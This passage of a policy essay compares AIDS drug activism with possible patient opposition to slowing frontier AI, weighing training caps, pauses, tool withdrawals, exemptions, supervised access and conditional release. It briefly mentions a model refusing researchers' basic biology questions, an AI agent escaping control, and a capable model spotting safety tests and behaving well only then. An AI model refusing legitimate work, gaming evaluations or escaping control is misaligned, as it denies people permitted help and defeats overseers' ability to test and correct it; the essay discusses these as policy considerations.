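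Allies are even easier to find. President Trump and investors such as Marc Andreessen already oppose a slowdown, and smaller companies may join them. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported for NPR that critics expect a slowdown to strengthen the largest developers just as others are trying to catch up. Doctors are less dependable allies, since the AMA, the largest American doctors' association, has asked the FDA for risk-based oversight of generative AI in medicine.

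These allies have had little reason to recruit patients, because until now they have been winning without their help. The deregulators of the 1980s needed dying patients to win over liberal Democrats. Opponents of pacing would need patients for the same reason if the new Democratic majority in the House took up a pacing law.

### Risking one's own life and risking other people's

Martin Delaney argued that patients should decide which risks to take with their own bodies. The drug suramin may have hastened some deaths, but the people who died had taken it in the hope of living longer. But nobody can take the risks of a frontier AI model alone. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or if its developers lose control of it, most of the people harmed will not have agreed to the risk.

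A dying patient may take an untested drug, but may not test it by putting it in a city's water supply. Few people would disagree, even if the patient had no other way to learn whether it works.

Supporters of faster AI can answer that the AIDS activists put other people at risk too. When thousands of people took ddI outside the trials, later patients may have waited longer for reliable answers about the drug, without having agreed to the delay. There could also be physical harm, because weak treatment lets HIV develop resistance, and a person with resistant virus can pass it to someone who has never taken the drug.

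Delay also endangers people who did not choose it, such as a woman with ALS who has not agreed to wait for safer AI. Newton writes that the people asking for caution would not be the ones harmed by it. His example is a patient in a community hospital whose sepsis alert never sounds. If nobody may be exposed to a danger they have not accepted, then it is wrong to build powerful AI slowly as well as quickly.

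This is a good answer to anyone who thinks consent settles the matter, but the two cases still differ. Researchers could make up for weak evidence about ddI with a later trial, and did so within months, but nobody could undo a catastrophe that killed most people. Most legal systems also treat endangering a stranger as worse than failing to rescue one. ACT UP rejected that distinction when it accused the FDA of killing by delay, and anyone who counts only lives will reject it too. For such a person, whether to slow AI depends on how much danger the delay would remove.

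When people can't consent one by one, governments usually rely on a collective decision. In September 2026, Amodei gave this as one reason for pacing AI, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that public debate takes time. Voting does little to protect the dying, because they are always a small minority. They can still persuade the majority, as people with AIDS did, but their case would be harder to make about AI.

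ACT UP's members could argue that the risk was theirs to take, and that argument is difficult to reject when the person making it is in front of you. Opponents of an AI slowdown must ask healthy people to accept a danger for the sake of the sick, and justify this with an estimate of total lives saved. William Wardell and Sam Peltzman made that kind of argument about drugs in the 1970s, and it had very little effect on the law.

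### Three ways to slow AI

A government could cap the training of future models, pause AI so broadly that medical software stalls, or withdraw a tool that patients already use. Withdrawing a tool is most likely to provoke a movement.

| Condition | AIDS drugs, 1988–1991 | Cap on training | Broad pause | Withdrawal of a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named product | Yes, such as ddI | No | Yes, but few patients know of it | Yes |
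| People who know they would die without it | Yes, or believed so | No | Very few | Perhaps some |
| One body to blame | The FDA | Only under a licensing law | The government | Whoever ordered it |
| Existing community | Gay networks | Separate disease groups | Doctors and hospitals | The tool's users |
| Demand officials can grant | Early access | Lifting the cap | Exempting medicine | Restoring the tool |
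| Likely allies | Deregulators, later Bristol-Myers | Investors, some AI companies | Makers of medical devices | The developer |

A cap on training, such as the one in the law Amodei outlined in November 2026, would let doctors and patients keep every tool they already had. The people it harmed would be those who died years later of diseases that a model that was never trained might have helped cure, and nobody could identify them.

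A cap could still lead patients to campaign if a company had already trained a powerful model but was not allowed to use it. Suppose the company announced that the model had designed a promising drug for ALS. Patients would then have something specific to demand, much as AIDS activists had ddI. The company would have a strong commercial reason to make this claim, so patients would need independent scientists to check it.

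Newton fears a broad pause. He objects that a slowdown "has no way to tell the difference between the tools", so hospitals might have to stop using software that detects strokes. Nobody prominent has proposed this, but a badly written law could have that effect.

Even then, most of the victims would not know they were victims. In the Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found about seven more of every hundred breast cancers at screening. If hospitals switched the software off, no woman whose cancer was missed could tell whether the software would have caught it. Radiologists and the companies that make AI-enabled medical devices would notice the change immediately. They already have lobbyists, and Congress would probably exempt medicine before many patients had heard of the problem.

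If the pause stopped a trial of an AI-designed drug, the patients in it would know what they had been taking, and some would believe it was keeping them alive. A few hundred of them could form a more determined group than millions of women who attend screening.

Withdrawing a tool takes away something people know they have. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students and offered others a choice between a mug and cash. The students who had been given a mug wanted about $7 to sell it, while the others valued it at about $3. Users of GPT-4o showed a similar attachment when OpenAI removed the model.

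A medical tool could matter far more than a friendly chatbot. People with ALS who can no longer speak might rely on one model to talk to their families, or parents might use it to manage a child's rare disease. If the government withdrew the model, its users could name it, find one another online and ask for it back. An official could grant the request the same day. The developer would probably support them, unless it was the one that had withdrawn the model.

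The tool would have to lack a good substitute and stay unavailable for longer than Anthropic's two models did in June 2026. The government would also have more reason to resist than the FDA had. In Daniel Carpenter's model, protest increases the blame an agency faces for delay, which the agency weighs against the damage a bad approval would do to its reputation. That damage would be much greater for an AI model that helped kill strangers than for a drug that harmed some of the people who took it. If it were ten times as great, protesters would have to generate ten times as much blame to have the same effect.

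### Exemptions, supervised access and conditional release

The AIDS reforms gave patients drugs without making the FDA approve every drug at once, and officials could try similar compromises on AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether drug-style approval would suit frontier models.

Carpenter and Ezell found several ways in which drug-style approval fits AI poorly. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, but an AI product is hard to define when a company can retrain the model or connect it to new tools. Drug trials estimate how often known kinds of harm occur, while nobody can put a reliable probability on some of the harms people fear from AI. Those harms can also spread well beyond the user. Several companies may share responsibility for one system, with one building the model, another adapting it and a third selling the result. Carpenter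 and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, but they think governments first need better tests and more experience with other kinds of regulation.

#### Exempting narrow medical AI

The easiest compromise to write is an exemption for narrow medical tools, since software that only reads breast scans can't plan a cyberattack. Most such tools wouldn't be covered by a frontier law anyway, because both *Certified Safe* and Amodei's proposals apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

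Narrow AI systems are not always safe, however. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug company reported that they had reversed a program that normally steered new drugs away from toxicity. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules. A rule that exempted all drug-discovery software would have exempted this program.

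A computing threshold can also cover safe models, as *Certified Safe* concedes. A very large model trained only on medical scans would be an example. The biggest difficulty is that much of the hoped-for benefit comes from general models. If Congress exempted a general model because doctors use it, the exemption would also apply when criminals used it. An exemption wouldn't help if Congress capped training instead, because the new model would never be built.

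#### Supervised access for researchers

The parallel track program gave ddI to people who could not join a trial. A similar scheme could give approved cancer laboratories access to a model closed to the public. The developer would check users' identities and log their requests. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked researchers' basic biology questions, and such a scheme would have helped those researchers.

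The scheme works by trusting people, because the questions alone do not reveal enough. A researcher designing a vaccine and a terrorist designing a virus may both ask how a virus infects cells. But the more laboratories take part, the greater the chance that one of them lets the wrong person in. If each laboratory has a 1 percent chance of such a failure in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

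1 − 0.99ⁿ

for n laboratories. That is about 10 percent for ten laboratories and 63 percent for a hundred. A patient who took ddI at home added little to anyone else's danger, but every new user of a dangerous model adds some. Developers can limit the harm by keeping the model on their own servers and closing an account when they see misuse.

Supervision also does not prevent a model from acting against its users' wishes. A well-meaning cancer researcher could start an AI agent that then escapes control. A small list of approved laboratories would favor famous institutions, much as d4T went mostly to white patients with private doctors.

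#### Conditional release

A regulator could also copy accelerated approval by letting a developer release a model that had passed its safety tests, on condition that the developer kept studying how it behaved. Amodei proposed part of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Outside testers would examine large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

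The tests would serve as surrogate endpoints, and they could mislead as CD4 counts did in the Concorde trial. Unlike a blood count, a test could also mislead because a capable model might detect it and behave well in response. Follow-up studies help only if officials can act on bad results. Officials can make a company switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but they can't recall copies that people have downloaded or stolen. Some of the danger may come before any release, since companies use new models internally, so *Certified Safe* calls for supervision to begin before training.

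Companies would also need a reason to finish the follow-up. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies obey the FDA because they can't sell anything without its approval, whereas large technology companies budget for fines. Once a model is on sale, the regulator's main threat would therefore be to withdraw it. By then people would depend on the model, and they would protest losing it in a way they would not protest a cap on training. The FDA ran into this problem in 2025 when it tried to stop shipments of Elevidys. An AI regulator could reduce it by making developers keep the previous model available for users to go back to.

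#### Faster drug trials

All three compromises require someone to separate the medical uses of a general model from its dangerous ones. Another of Amodei's proposals avoids this by changing how regulators treat the drugs that AI helps invent, rather than restricting the AI models. In the same June essay, he wrote that he worried more about regulators slowing these drugs than about them missing a danger. He wants the FDA to prepare now to accept AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests, and to use more flexible forms of accelerated approval.

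Amodei says a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. A reform that cut a year from that would offset a one-year AI slowdown for every drug AI designed, and it would also help people waiting for drugs that AI had no part in. Patient groups already know how to ask for such changes, and officials have the power to make them.

The danger is that the FDA would repeat the mistakes it made with weak drugs. Amodei's list includes new surrogate endpoints and "synthetic control arms", which use existing data in place of some of the patients in a control group. One of the AZT trial's investigators thought AZT would probably have failed such a test. Amodei expects AI to produce many drugs as powerful as the protease inhibitors, and these shortcuts are reasonable for drugs that powerful but much riskier for drugs like Relyvrio.

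### How dangerous is overregulation?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks overregulating AI is far less dangerous than letting it develop too freely. In a 2022 essay, she argued that people in AI had dismissed slowing it down as impossible or useless without thinking hard about it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Matuschak notes that Grace contrasts researchers' enormous ambitions for AI with their modest ideas for restraining it.

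One reason to agree with Grace is that governments can repeal a bad rule, but the worst outcomes of AI would be irreversible. The harm from excessive caution grows year by year, and voters who see other countries doing better can demand a change. This argument favors risking too much regulation at first and relaxing it later.

R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* takes the opposite side. In it, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call the growing number of proposals to regulate algorithms an "onslaught" and oppose requiring companies to get permission before they release new AI applications. The Cato Institute makes a similar case against the government's current testing of models, and objects especially to standards that look arbitrary. Both groups generally favor lighter regulation, but whatever the risks of AI, a developer can't design a model to meet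 a standard it doesn't know.

Some people who want AI to slow down share part of this worry. One of them, the programmer behind the essay *Conflicted on AI Politics*, thinks that reflexive opposition to new housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops has done a lot of harm, and is uneasy about joining a movement that opposes AI in the same spirit.

Grace's essay lists vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, among the technologies that people have held back, an example that should trouble her side. The FDA barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, and no patient movement arose to fight the ban, though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a vaccine would have prevented, since lifting the ban did not quickly produce one.

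Governments can repeal bad rules, but they seldom do unless someone demands it. The 1962 drug law went largely unchanged for 25 years, until patients who knew they were dying demanded changes. If the people who would gain from frontier AI are as hard to organize as they appear to be, an overly strict AI rule could also last a long time. Congress could guard against this by giving any pacing law an expiry date, so its supporters would have to argue for it again.
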